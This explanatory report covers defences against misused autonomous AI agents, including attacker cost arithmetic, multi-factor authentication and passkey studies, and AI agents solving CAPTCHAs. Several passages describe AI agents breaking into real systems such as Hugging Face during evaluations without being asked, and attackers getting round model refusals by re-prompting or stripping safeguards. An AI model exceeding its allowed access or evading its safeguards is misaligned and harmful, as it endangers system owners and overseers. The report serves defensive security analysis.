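# Protecting the internet and its users against misused autonomous AI agents

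## How outside protections work and why partial ones can help

An autonomous agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps on computers and online services with little human direction. Its user sets a goal, such as booking a trip or checking a website for flaws, and the agent opens the pages, fills in the forms and tries another approach when one fails. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, because agents act on the world outside the conversation. It also distinguishes them from conventional software, which needs exact instructions, because agents can work from vague ones.

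Fraud, break-ins and spam consist largely of routine chores. Misuse means that a person uses an agent to cause harm. Agents can also do harm that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. In both cases, agents often get into systems the same way. Models from four companies reached real systems during tests that summer, and Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, which criminals also do.

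Protections outside the agent create friction, meaning any added cost, delay or risk of failure for an attacker. Very few of them stop a determined attacker outright, so most of the case for them depends on showing that they can be useful without doing so.

### What a misused agent needs

Someone might want an agent to break into customers' accounts at online shops and spend their gift-card balances. The agent needs an AI model. Its user can buy access to one from an AI company or an illegal reseller, or download an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can copy. An AI company can check who its customers are and cut off those it catches misusing its models, but it can't do this to people who run a downloaded model.

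The agent also needs email addresses, phone numbers, a server to work from and, often, residential proxies, which are home internet connections that make its traffic look ordinary. Suppliers of these can run identity checks. Network operators can filter suspicious traffic and help clean up botnets, which are groups of infected devices that attackers control.

Then the agent has to reach the shop. The shop can try to tell people from software, set a rate limit (a cap on how many requests a client may make in a given time), or ask automated visitors to sign their requests under a protocol such as Web Bot Auth. If the agent instead emails or calls customers to trick them into revealing their passwords, the mail and telephone networks can verify the sender or caller.

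An agent needs either a working password or a flaw in the shop's software to get in. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, makes many stolen passwords useless, and patches fix known flaws. Decoys and monitoring can expose an agent that is still looking for a way in. At the last step, when the agent tries to cash out, shops and payment companies can cap the amounts and delay or reverse transfers.

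A break anywhere in this sequence can ruin the scheme, but nearly every step has substitutes, and the attacker will use whichever is cheapest at the time. Some crimes also skip steps. When a spy copies a file, for example, there is no payment for a bank to reverse.

### Changing the model, or changing what surrounds it

Most of these protections leave the AI model itself unchanged. Much safety research focuses on the model instead. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, filter their inputs and outputs, or restrict who gets access. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call such measures capability-modifying and contrast them with adaptation, which means reducing the harm from AI without changing which abilities exist or who has them. They want both, and they doubt that work on models will be enough by itself, for reasons that still hold.

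Rules for AI developers become harder to apply as training gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of computing, by an estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule that applied above a fixed level of ability would therefore cover ever smaller developers and might one day cover private individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues consider both impractical and undesirable.

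A small team that has a model's parameters can also remove its safeguards cheaply, and other users can get around many safeguards with cleverly worded prompts. Some developers release models without any safeguards. Models also leak. Meta's Llama was on the open internet a week after Meta had offered it to researchers on request. Even a safeguard that works may block legitimate uses. For example, one that stops a model from answering questions about virology makes it less useful to medical students as well as to would-be poisoners.

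Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described attackers who get by with older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. When the model refuses, they start a new session and ask again (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Attackers also don't have to wait long for better models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has suggested that open-weight models trail the strongest ones by four to six months, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

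Chan and colleagues argue that agents from many developers will deal with one another and with strangers, and that no single developer's training governs all of those encounters. They compare this to road safety, which relies on changes to the road, such as traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, as well as on driver training. They call the AI equivalent of these road features "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape what agents can do to the world, and they give it three functions.

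- **Attribution** ties an agent's actions to a person or company, or certifies facts about the agent. The model here is the car's licence plate. The identity need not be public: an intermediary could hold it and release it only for legal action.
- **Interaction** covers the terms on which agents deal with others, for instance a separate channel for agent traffic on a website, or a layer at which a person can step in and halt an action.
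- **Response** means finding and repairing harm, through incident reports and through rollbacks that undo what an agent did.

Outside protections vary widely in how many parties must take part. An identity for agents is useless until others recognise it, whereas a company that builds a way to undo an agent's mistakes benefits at once, even if no other company builds one. Criminals won't volunteer to identify their agents, so attribution works against misuse only where services refuse or restrict agents without an identity.

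Bernardi and colleagues sort protections by when they act. They divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation works on the last three. Their example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a company's staff deceptive messages tailored to each recipient to reach sensitive files. The company can *avoid* the attack by making staff names and contact details hard to find, and the state can help by making punishment credible. The company can *defend* by training staff, flagging suspect emails and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. It can *remedy* a successful theft if it has already planted false documents among the real ones, so that buyers can't rely on the stolen files.

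Both papers describe protections one might build, but neither measures how much any of them achieves, and Bernardi and colleagues expressly make no claim about the merits of their examples. The attacker's costs and gains help explain why a partial protection might still be worth having.

### The attacker's arithmetic

Suppose an attacker makes *N* attempts. Each costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and brings in *V* when it succeeds. The expected profit is

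*N*(*pV* − *c*)

An attempt is profitable only if *pV* is larger than *c*. Defenders can change any of the four variables. Better logins and faster patches lower *p*, payment caps and reversals lower *V*, and rate limits lower *N*. Identity checks by suppliers raise *c*, as does a real chance of prison, if one counts that as a cost.

In an invented example of the gift-card scheme, each attempt at first costs 50 cents and has a 1% chance of success, and a success is worth $100. The shops then add a barrier that cuts the success rate to 0.3%. Later, a cheap agent replaces the people doing the work.

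| Situation (all figures invented) | *N* | *c* | *p* | *V* | Profit | Accounts robbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 10,000 | $0.50 | 1% | $100 | +$5,000 | 100 |
| Barrier added | 10,000 | $0.50 | 0.3% | $100 | −$2,000 | 30 |
| Barrier, cheap agent | 10,000 | $0.05 | 0.3% | $100 | +$2,500 | 30 |
| Barrier, cheap agent, more attempts | 100,000 | $0.05 | 0.3% | $100 | +$25,000 | 300 |

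A partial protection can stop theft completely by making it unprofitable. The barrier still lets through three attempts in every thousand, but the average attempt now loses the thief 20 cents. A rational thief therefore stops, and the number of robbed accounts falls to zero rather than to 30.

Cheaper labour makes the scheme profitable again, even though the barrier works as well as before. Since each attempt now earns money, the thief has reason to make more of them, and in the last row more customers lose their balances than when there was no barrier. A cost that doesn't fall with the price of labour can help the defender. If each attempt also used up 30 cents' worth of phone numbers and freshly verified accounts, *c* would be 35 cents against an expected return of 30, and the thief would lose money again.

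One measurement of how low *c* has fallen comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built without planting any flaw for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. KBY Technologies gives the median cost per success as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At that price per attempt, an attacker who succeeds against only one real company in a hundred needs each break-in to be worth $16,800 to break even.

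That last figure is only an illustration. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a configuration mistake gave them more internal access than intended, and the simulated company had no security staff. A real attack might cost much more, but it might also get cheaper, since AISI regards its results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

Several weak barriers can also stop most attempts when combined. Suppose that 30% of attempts get past one barrier, 20% get past another and 50% get past a third. If the barriers are independent, so that getting past one makes an attempt no more likely to get past the next, then 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%, of attempts get past all three.

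The barriers may well not be independent, though. Suppose one attempt in ten comes from malware on the victim's own computer, where the victim is already logged in, and passes every barrier. If the overall pass rates stay at 30%, 20% and 50%, the remaining nine-tenths of attempts must pass the individual barriers only about 22%, 11% and 44% of the time, and those that pass all three make up only about 1% of all attempts. Adding the malware attempts brings the total to about 11%, nearly four times the figure for independent barriers, even though each barrier performs as well as before when tested alone. In the worst case, every attempt that passes the strictest barrier also passes the other two, so 20% get through and the two weaker barriers add no protection.

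Defences can also fail for many victims at once. When many companies give their customers' data to the same supplier, their separate defences matter little if the supplier is breached. On 13 November 2026, a cyberattack on KARTE, a service of the Japanese company Plaid, led to data breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). MM Research Institute, whose survey the article reports, counted 237 breaches that month, 52 of them at such suppliers. Until the summer, there had been fewer than ten a month at suppliers.

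These calculations are about averages and fit attackers who don't care whom they steal from. Such attackers leave a well-defended shop for a weaker one, which helps the first shop more than the internet as a whole. An attacker who wants one particular company's designs, or one dissident's mailbox, can't switch targets and may value success at far more than any barrier could add to the cost of the attack. That attacker will also keep trying. At a 3% chance of success per attempt, 23 independent attempts give slightly better than even odds of at least one success, and 100 give 95%. In practice the attacker learns from each failure, which raises those odds, while the defender may notice and close the gap, which lowers them. Against this kind of attacker, partial barriers mostly delay the attack and make it easier to detect, which helps only if someone is watching for it.

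### Attacks in autumn 2026

For months officials had warned of a surge in attacks. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, said that AI would transform hacking within months. But on 22 September Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates and that there was still no comparable rise in attacks.

That changed on 24 November, when three officials of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency, described in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were taking "agentic offensive frameworks", software that security professionals use to test their own clients' defences, and running them on cheap open models or on illegally resold access. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) names Artex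 as the framework drawing the most attention. The frameworks search more thoroughly and work faster than people without such tools, and they cost little to run. Loui gave Johnson an example from a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked for a way in, without suggesting a method, and 90 minutes later the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's software handled database queries.

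The NCSC officials were nonetheless fairly calm. None of the weaknesses was new, the activity was noisy enough for defenders to detect, and good security practice would have prevented "nearly everything" the agency had seen. This is the best evidence that ordinary outside protections still work against agents, but it is limited. The officials gave no count of incidents, and the agency sees only attacks that somebody detects and reports, so its sample will miss quiet ones. The officials also warned that future frameworks may favour stealth. The agency sounded more worried a week later, when it responded to the Zero Energy result in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into a proportion of British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its basic standards.

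In Japan, reports of personal data breaches through unauthorised access rose from 166 in April to 303 in September, according to the privacy regulator's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (Personal Information Protection Commission, 2026). There were another 830 in the first 16 days of October, about five times September's daily rate. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the total since April as 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year.

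The increase is too large to dismiss, but it probably overstates the growth in separate attacks. The figures are preliminary, and when a contractor loses a client's data, both may report the same event. However, the tally excludes finance and telecommunications, so it could miss attacks there. Reporting such as Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, but the regulator's figures can't confirm this because they include nothing about AI.

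Many old weaknesses may have gone unexploited for so long partly because attackers held back. Breaking into a neglected server used to take skill and hours of dull work. Most people with the skill had honest jobs, and the criminals among them had richer targets, so many insecure systems were left alone. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, came close to this argument when he blamed the growing danger on weaknesses that organisations had tolerated "for far too long" and that attackers can now find at scale (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

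An agent removes much of that restraint, because its user needs neither the skill nor the patience. The argument is hard to test, since attacks that people didn't bother to make leave no record. But it fits well with the British account of a sudden rise in attacks that used old flaws and no new techniques. It is also consistent with the NCSC's view that good practice would stop nearly everything, since many organisations had neglected good practice without being harmed. The argument does make past success a less reliable guide to the future, because a protection that held up for ten years may have faced few serious attempts.

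People also disagree about how much effort should go into such protections. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want a broad portfolio of defences, in which alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, is only one part. They call societal resilience "the most neglected component today" and say it must become central. They were announcing a research organisation that will work on resilience, among other things, and they offer no measure of the neglect. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion for work it also describes as resilience, according to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*. A pledge of that size makes it harder to argue that resilience is neglected in funding, though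 the money still has to be turned into protections such as patched servers and better logins.

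## Stronger logins against automated account theft

Stronger logins matter because passwords are easy to get. Data breaches have leaked billions of them, and many people use the same one on several sites.

### How software steals accounts in bulk

Credential stuffing is an automated attack that tries passwords stolen from one service on many others. The attacker starts with usernames and passwords from a breach at, for example, a games forum. A bot, which is any software that uses an online service automatically, enters each pair on the login page of a shop or a bank. It often spreads the attempts over many internet addresses so that no single address sends a suspicious number. Most attempts fail, but the bot records the pairs that work, and the attacker then empties or sells those accounts.

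*Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019) describes collections of 450 million, 600 million and 2.2 billion leaked credentials. It also cites an earlier study of Google accounts in which 6.9% of leaked credentials still worked, some years after the leak. At that rate, a list of a million username and password pairs would open 69,000 accounts if the password were the only protection. Each attempt costs the attacker almost nothing, so even a much lower success rate can be profitable.

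Attackers can guess passwords without leaked data. They can try many common passwords on one account, but most services slow or block a visitor after a few failed attempts. Password spraying avoids this by trying one common password on thousands of accounts, so each account has only one failed attempt.

eWeek describes a 2019 breach at the software company Citrix in which password spraying gave attackers access to six terabytes of data. At Dunkin' Donuts, attackers took over customers' loyalty accounts and aimed to sell them to people who would spend the stored balances.

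### Checking passwords against known breaches

A service can try to find reused passwords before an attacker does. Thomas and colleagues designed a way to check passwords against a company's list of leaked ones without letting the company see the passwords being checked.

To check whether a username and password have leaked, the browser puts them through a hash, a one-way calculation, to get a value *H*. It disguises *H* with a secret number *a* and sends the result, *H*ᵃ, to the server with the first two bytes of *H*. The server has sorted the hashes of more than 4 billion leaked credentials into 65,536 groups by their first two bytes and disguised them all with its own secret number *b*. It returns the matching group and *H*ᵃᵇ. The browser removes *a*, which leaves *H*ᵇ, and looks for that value in the group. The server can read only the two bytes, which some 60,000 leaked credentials share,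 and the browser can't read the other entries. Thomas and colleagues put the running cost at $85,500 a year for 500,000 users, or about 17 cents each.

Nearly 670,000 people installed the check in their Chrome browsers in February and early March 2019. Of their 21 million logins, 1.5% used a leaked username and password. The rate was 0.3% at financial sites and 6.3% at entertainment sites. Users changed the password after 26% of the warnings and chose to ignore another 26%. About half the warnings had no recorded response by the end of the four weeks.

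These users had chosen to install a security tool, so they were probably more careful than most people. Thomas and colleagues suggest this as one reason they found a lower rate than the earlier 6.9%. They counted changed passwords but didn't measure how many thefts the changes prevented. Such checks also can't warn about a breach that nobody has discovered yet.

### Codes, prompts and keys

Many services decide at each login whether a password is enough. They look at the visitor's location, network address, device and browser, and ask for more proof if something is unusual. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) explains how Google does this. Google's software picks the strongest challenge that the real owner should be able to meet, and a visitor who fails can't switch to a weaker kind. Multi-factor authentication goes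 further by making a second proof a standard part of logging in.

The weakest challenges require only facts, such as the owner's recovery email address or the place of the last login. A one-time code is better because it shows that the visitor has the owner's phone. The service can text the code, or an app can calculate it from the current time and a secret key shared with the service. The service does the same calculation to check the code, which changes every 30 to 60 seconds. With an approval prompt, the owner's phone shows a message about the login, often with the device and location, and the owner taps "Yes" or "No".

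A fake login page can defeat both codes and prompts. Suppose a customer follows a link in a phishing email to a copy of their bank's website. They enter their password, and the fake page passes it to the real bank, which texts them a code. They type the code into the fake page, and the attacker's software enters it at the real bank a second later. Both the password and the code are correct, and the bank can't tell from the code where the customer typed it. Codes generated by an app have the same weakness, because the app can't detect which page the customer is visiting. If the bank uses a prompt instead, the customer may well approve it because they are expecting one, although an unfamiliar location could give the attacker away.

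Passkeys and hardware security keys close this gap by making the site's address part of the proof. When a customer registers, their device creates a private key and a matching public key for that site alone. The site stores the public key and never sees the private one. At each login, the site sends a new random number *r*. The browser adds *d*, the address of the page that is actually open, and the device produces a digital signature over both:

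*s* = Sign(private key, *r*, *d*)

The site uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that *r* is the number it just sent and *d* is its own address. On a fake page, the device finds no key registered for that address, so it signs nothing. Even if an attacker obtained a signature there, it would contain the fake address and the real site would reject it. The customer doesn't have to notice that the page is fake. Someone who steals the site's database gets only public keys, which can't be used to log in elsewhere.

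A hardware key is a small separate device that the user plugs in or taps. A passkey is usually stored on a phone or computer, and many people sync their passkeys between devices through an account with Apple, Google or another provider.

### What Google found in 2018

Doerfler and colleagues tested these differences on real attacks against Google accounts. They collected 300,000 login attempts by bots, 50,867 challenges that Google had shown to phishers with stolen passwords, and 453 challenges from attacks on 214 people whom attackers had targeted individually. All came from February to May 2018. The researchers then measured how often each type of challenge had kept the attacker out.

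| Challenge | Bots stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | 2 of 2 |
| Approval prompt | 100% | 99% | 90% (±9) |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% (±6) |
| Code from an app | 100% (±3) | 94% (±7) | too few cases |
| Code to a backup email address | 100% | 92% (±3) | too few cases |
| Stating the recovery email address | 73% | 68% | 79% (±26) |
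| Stating the phone number | 100% (±16) | 26% | 50% (±20) |
| Stating the last login location | 100% (±28) | 10% | too few cases |

The brackets give the margin of error in percentage points where it is three or more. The security-key results rest on very few cases, so how the keys work is a better reason to trust them. The evidence for a difference between text messages and prompts is stronger, and Doerfler and colleagues suggest that the location shown on a prompt helped some victims spot the fraud.

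An attacker who gave up or asked for a different challenge counts as stopped in this table. Phishers, for example, skipped 45% of the approval prompts. Some bots may only have been checking whether a password worked, and Doerfler and colleagues warn that their study probably underestimates what bots can do. The bot sample also includes only bots that Google's own detector recognised, so the perfect scores in the first column apply only to automated attacks that Google could see in 2018.

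Extra login challenges also keep some legitimate users out of their accounts. Google showed challenges to 300,000 users on familiar devices or networks, and only 35% passed an approval prompt and 45% passed a text-message code. Most of those who failed had left or skipped the challenge. Google gave them a button to do so after five seconds, so the real pass rates are probably higher. Across the study, more than 97% of users got into their accounts within a short time.

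### Microsoft's study and Google's automatic enrolment

*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) examines work accounts that use Microsoft's login system. Specialists reviewed accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022 and confirmed 1,525 takeovers of accounts with multi-factor authentication and 15,195 of accounts without it. Because they could not review every account, the researchers used a random sample to estimate the share of all takeovers that the review had caught in each group. The share was about 2.6% for accounts with multi-factor authentication and about 0.2% for the others. Dividing the confirmed counts by these shares gives roughly 59,000 takeovers of accounts with multi-factor authentication and roughly 7 million of accounts without it.

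These totals amount to 0.0079% of accounts with multi-factor authentication and 1.0071% of those without, so the rate was 99.2% lower for accounts that had it. Some of that difference probably has other causes. Employers that require a second factor may also have better-managed computers and more careful staff. The review also started from suspicious activity, so it could have missed takeovers that didn't look suspicious, including some by attackers who had learned to get past the second factor.

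A smaller part of the study deals with the first problem better, because the attackers already had the right password. Meyer and colleagues found that multi-factor authentication stopped 98.6% of the attacks on 7,861 protected accounts where someone had tried a leaked password. Text-message codes failed in 1.66% of cases, and Microsoft's authenticator app in just under 1%.

Google's automatic enrolment removed another source of bias, since users hadn't chosen two-step login for themselves. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reported that Google had turned it on for over 150 million people and had seen a 50% fall in compromised accounts among them. But *Making sign-in safer and more convenient* (Mardini and Kim, 2021) said that Google enrolled only accounts that already had suitable backup methods. According to 9to5Google, Google described the 50% as a comparison with people who weren't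 enrolled, so the two groups differed from the start. Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* noted that Google also didn't say how many accounts had been compromised.

A halving is much less than Microsoft's 99%, most likely because Google was already challenging suspicious logins and giving stronger challenges to users with a phone on file. Enrolment made the second step routine for people who already had much of its benefit. The two figures may therefore be compatible. Microsoft's is closer to the effect of adding a second factor where there was none, while Google's is closer to the effect of asking for it more often.

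### Strong authentication for payments in Europe

European law requires "strong customer authentication" for many electronic payments. The payer must give two of three kinds of proof: something they know, something they have, or something they are, such as a fingerprint. For a remote payment, the check produces a code that is valid only for one amount and one payee, so a thief can't reuse it to send money elsewhere. Payment companies may skip the check for some payments, including small contactless purchases and those they judge to be low-risk.

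The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) uses figures from payment companies across the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries). For card payments within the area in 2024, the fraud rate was twice as high without strong authentication as with it. For payments to companies outside the area, where the law may not require strong authentication, the rate without it was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments. Remote card payments that skipped the check had fraud rates between 0.01% and 0.17% of their value, depending on the reason for skipping it, compared with an average of 0.033% for all card payments.

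Companies tend to skip the check on payments that look safe, which should make fraud less common among unchecked payments, so the twofold difference is more impressive. However, thieves also look for payments that will escape the check, so some of the fraud it prevents may move to unchecked payments. The comparison can't show how much fraud the rule has eliminated and how much it has moved elsewhere.

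For credit transfers, in which a customer sends money directly from a bank account, the pattern is reversed, with more fraud among the authenticated payments. The EBA and ECB explain that banks apply the check to larger and riskier transfers, while many exempt ones go between a customer's own accounts or through secure company systems. Better authentication also doesn't solve the problem of thieves persuading customers to make payments themselves. This accounted for 74% of transfer fraud by value in 2024, up from 65% the year before. Total transfer fraud rose by 24% to €2.5 billion. These figures imply that fraud by persuasion grew from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, while all other transfer fraud fell slightly, from about €0.7 billion to €0.65 billion. Customers bore around 85% of the losses on transfers.

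Strong authentication seems to have worked against the thefts it was meant to stop, but thieves have turned to manipulating legitimate users into authenticating fraudulent payments, a tactic the EBA (2025) warns about. In Ireland, losses to payment fraud rose by more than a quarter in 2025, to €180 million (The Irish Times, *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m*, 2026). International Banker's *Digital Fraud* (2026) links the growth of online scams partly to AI. That is plausible, but the European figures are broken down by method of fraud and don't show whether the thief used AI.

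### What changes with AI agents

In 2018, bots made little use of the leaked personal data that was readily available to criminals. They had passwords and often recovery email addresses, but in Google's sample they never supplied a correct phone number or past login location. An agent can search the leaked data, compare it with the victim's social media pages and try the likeliest answer. Login challenges that ask for personal facts will therefore probably stop far fewer automated attacks than they did in 2018. An agent still can't read a code on a phone it doesn't control, so it has to get the code from the owner.

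AI agents can make targeted phishing very cheap by researching each person, writing to them in their own language and answering their replies. In Google's study, text-message codes let through 4% of bulk phishing attacks and 24% of targeted ones. Doerfler and colleagues think the targeted attackers had better tools and could spend more time on each victim. If agents made ordinary phishing as effective as those targeted attacks, six times as many attempts would get past text-message codes, and the rate for approval prompts would rise from 1% to 10%. These estimates are rough, since the targeted sample was small and the people in it weren't typical users, but they suggest that text-message codes may come to block closer to 76% of phishing attacks than 96%.

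A passkey's check of the site's address works equally well against persuasive and clumsy phishing messages, but attackers can still steal the session cookie that a site gives the browser after login. The browser sends this string of data with each request so that the user doesn't have to log in again, and anyone who copies it can often use the account until the session ends. A fake page that relays a password and code to the real site also receives the cookie. A passkey prevents this because the login fails, but malware on the victim's computer can copy the cookie however the victim logged in. Sites can limit the damage by ending sessions sooner, asking for the passkey again before a payment, or tying the session to a key stored in the device. People who use their own agents also need a way to grant them limited access instead of handing over a logged-in browser with its cookies.

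Attackers can also get around a strong login through account recovery. People lose their phones, so every service needs a way to let them back in, and an attacker can claim to have lost one too. Strict questions don't separate owners from attackers very well. When Google asked people recovering their accounts for a security answer, only 22% of those on familiar devices or networks passed, and only 13% passed when it asked for the date they had opened the account. Google compensates by asking several questions in a row and refusing attempts from risky devices or networks.

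At many companies, a help desk employee can reset a password or register a new phone for a caller who sounds convincing. An agent with a synthetic voice could keep calling, using details from leaked data, until one employee agrees. Doerfler and colleagues measured attempts to pass a challenge, so their figures don't include attackers who persuade someone to remove it. The help desk can call back on a number already on file or ask the account holder's manager to confirm the request. Both checks take time, and a caller who claims to be locked out before an important meeting will press staff to skip them.

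### How far passkeys have spread

Passkeys are now common on large consumer services. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025), from the industry body behind the passkey standards, found that 93% of accounts at participating companies could use a passkey, 36% had one, and 26% of logins used one. The participants, which the Alliance says included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and PayPal, had already invested in passkeys, so the figures are weak evidence about smaller sites.

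In May 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) estimated that 5 billion passkeys were in use. In its online survey of 11,000 people in ten countries, 75% had set up at least one passkey, and 49% used them regularly where they could. Workplaces are further behind. Of 1,400 managers at organisations with at least 500 employees, 68% said their organisation had introduced or was introducing passkeys for staff, but 57% said its everyday logins still relied on methods open to phishing.

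Even these numbers probably overstate the protection. Many sites that accept a passkey also accept a password and a text-message code, in case the user has lost the device. An attacker can choose the older method, or show the victim a page that falsely says passkeys are temporarily unavailable. The account is then only as safe as the text-message code. A company can switch off the older methods for its own staff and hand out spare hardware keys. This is harder for a shop with millions of customers, because some will lose their only device and the shop will want to let them back in.

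## Telling people from software

Credential stuffing and mass sign-ups take thousands of visits to the same few pages, more than anyone would make by hand. Many websites therefore try to tell whether a visitor is a person or a bot before they accept a password or open an account. The most familiar method is a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software. The name is short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart".

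### From distorted text to hidden scores

Early CAPTCHAs showed warped letters that the visitor had to retype. Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who coined the name in 2003, reasoned that websites would have a reliable test unless somebody wrote a program that could pass it, in which case AI research would have solved a hard problem. By 2018 one program could solve all 11 text schemes then in use on the 50 most popular websites.

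Websites switched to picture tasks, such as clicking every grid square that shows a traffic light, and later to small logic games, such as rotating an object into position. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which software improves until a task no longer reliably tells people from bots, and websites have to find another.

Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used service, now tries to avoid showing puzzles. It scores each visitor on browser characteristics, cookies and browsing history (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026, *Robot Visions*). In version 2, the visitor ticks a box labelled "I'm not a robot". Someone with a good score passes at once, and anyone else gets an image puzzle. Version 3 shows the visitor nothing and gives the website a score between 0.0 (highly suspicious) and 1.0 (very likely human). The website sets the passing score and decides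 what to do with visitors who fall below it.

Browser fingerprinting can supply part of such a score. A script on the page reads details such as the screen size, installed fonts, time zone and graphics hardware. The combination is often rare enough to identify a returning visitor who has deleted their cookies. It can also show that a browser is misreporting its device, for example when it identifies itself as a phone but has a desktop computer's graphics card. Some services also score behaviour, since a person takes a while to type an address and makes mistakes, whereas a simple bot fills in the whole form at once.

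### Paying people to solve them

Attackers could pay people to solve CAPTCHAs even before software could read the warped letters. A bot forwards the puzzle to a solving service, where a low-paid worker types the answer, and the bot enters it before the puzzle expires. Motoyama and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, studied these services in 2010 and found prices as low as $1,000 for a million solutions. They argued that a CAPTCHA should be judged by comparing the price of a solution with the value of what the CAPTCHA protects.

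Paying a tenth of a cent to have each CAPTCHA solved adds very little to the cost of credential stuffing. Trying a million stolen passwords would cost an extra $1,000. If 1% of them worked, the attacker would pay 10 cents more for each stolen account. But a spammer who expects to earn a twentieth of a cent from each blog comment would lose money, so CAPTCHAs still deter the least valuable abuse even when attackers can pay to have them solved.

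Software later became better than people at many of these tests. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) reports accuracy of 85% to 100% for bots, mostly above 96%, compared with 50% to 85% for people. Bots were also much faster on every type except reCAPTCHA's image puzzles, which took bots 17.5 seconds and people 18. People took 22 seconds when the image puzzle was part of a realistic task. The comparison may be a little unfair to people, because the researchers measured accuracy on distorted text by how often participants agreed on an answer, and people can read a smudged letter differently.

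The burden on legitimate users is easy to overlook because each person bears only a little of it. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) studied more than 3,600 people who encountered reCAPTCHA version 2 on a real website over 13 months, and concluded that websites should stop using it. Visual puzzles also exclude blind users unless the site offers an alternative, such as an audio test. People have become so used to odd verification steps that criminals now build fake CAPTCHAs, which instruct visitors to paste a malware-installing command into their computers.

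### AI agents on current CAPTCHAs

In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* found that the best AI agents performed far worse than humans on interactive puzzles that required dragging, counting or clicking in sequence. But in February 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that agents using leading models passed an animal-selection puzzle every time and a harder one called Bingo 80% to 90% of the time.

The most direct evidence about CAPTCHAs in actual use comes from Sivakorn and Gottlieb, whose automated solver passed 92.6% of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions using free AI models on an ordinary laptop. They started every session in a fresh browser with no history and no Google account, so that reCAPTCHA would always show an image puzzle. On single puzzles, the models were only 58% accurate for one type and 43.5% for the other. The session pass rate was probably much higher partly because reCAPTCHA can show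 several puzzles in a row, so one mistake doesn't fail the session. For example, four independent tries with a 50% chance each would give a 94% chance of at least one success.

Free solvers also lower attackers' costs, because a solver that runs on the attacker's own laptop costs almost nothing per try. By comparison, Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite a 2025 system that used a commercial AI model and passed 60.7% of puzzles at 2.4 cents a try. That is about 4 cents per success, or 40 times the lowest price for human solvers in 2010.

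General-purpose agents still have trouble with some puzzles. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) built ten types of simulated CAPTCHA and tested eight AI models available by spring 2026 on them. They then cluttered the page, made some puzzles harder, or checked how the agent reached its answer as well as the answer itself. This last check rejected, for example, solutions in which a puzzle piece moved in a way no hand would move it.

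| Share of puzzles passed | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Process also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |

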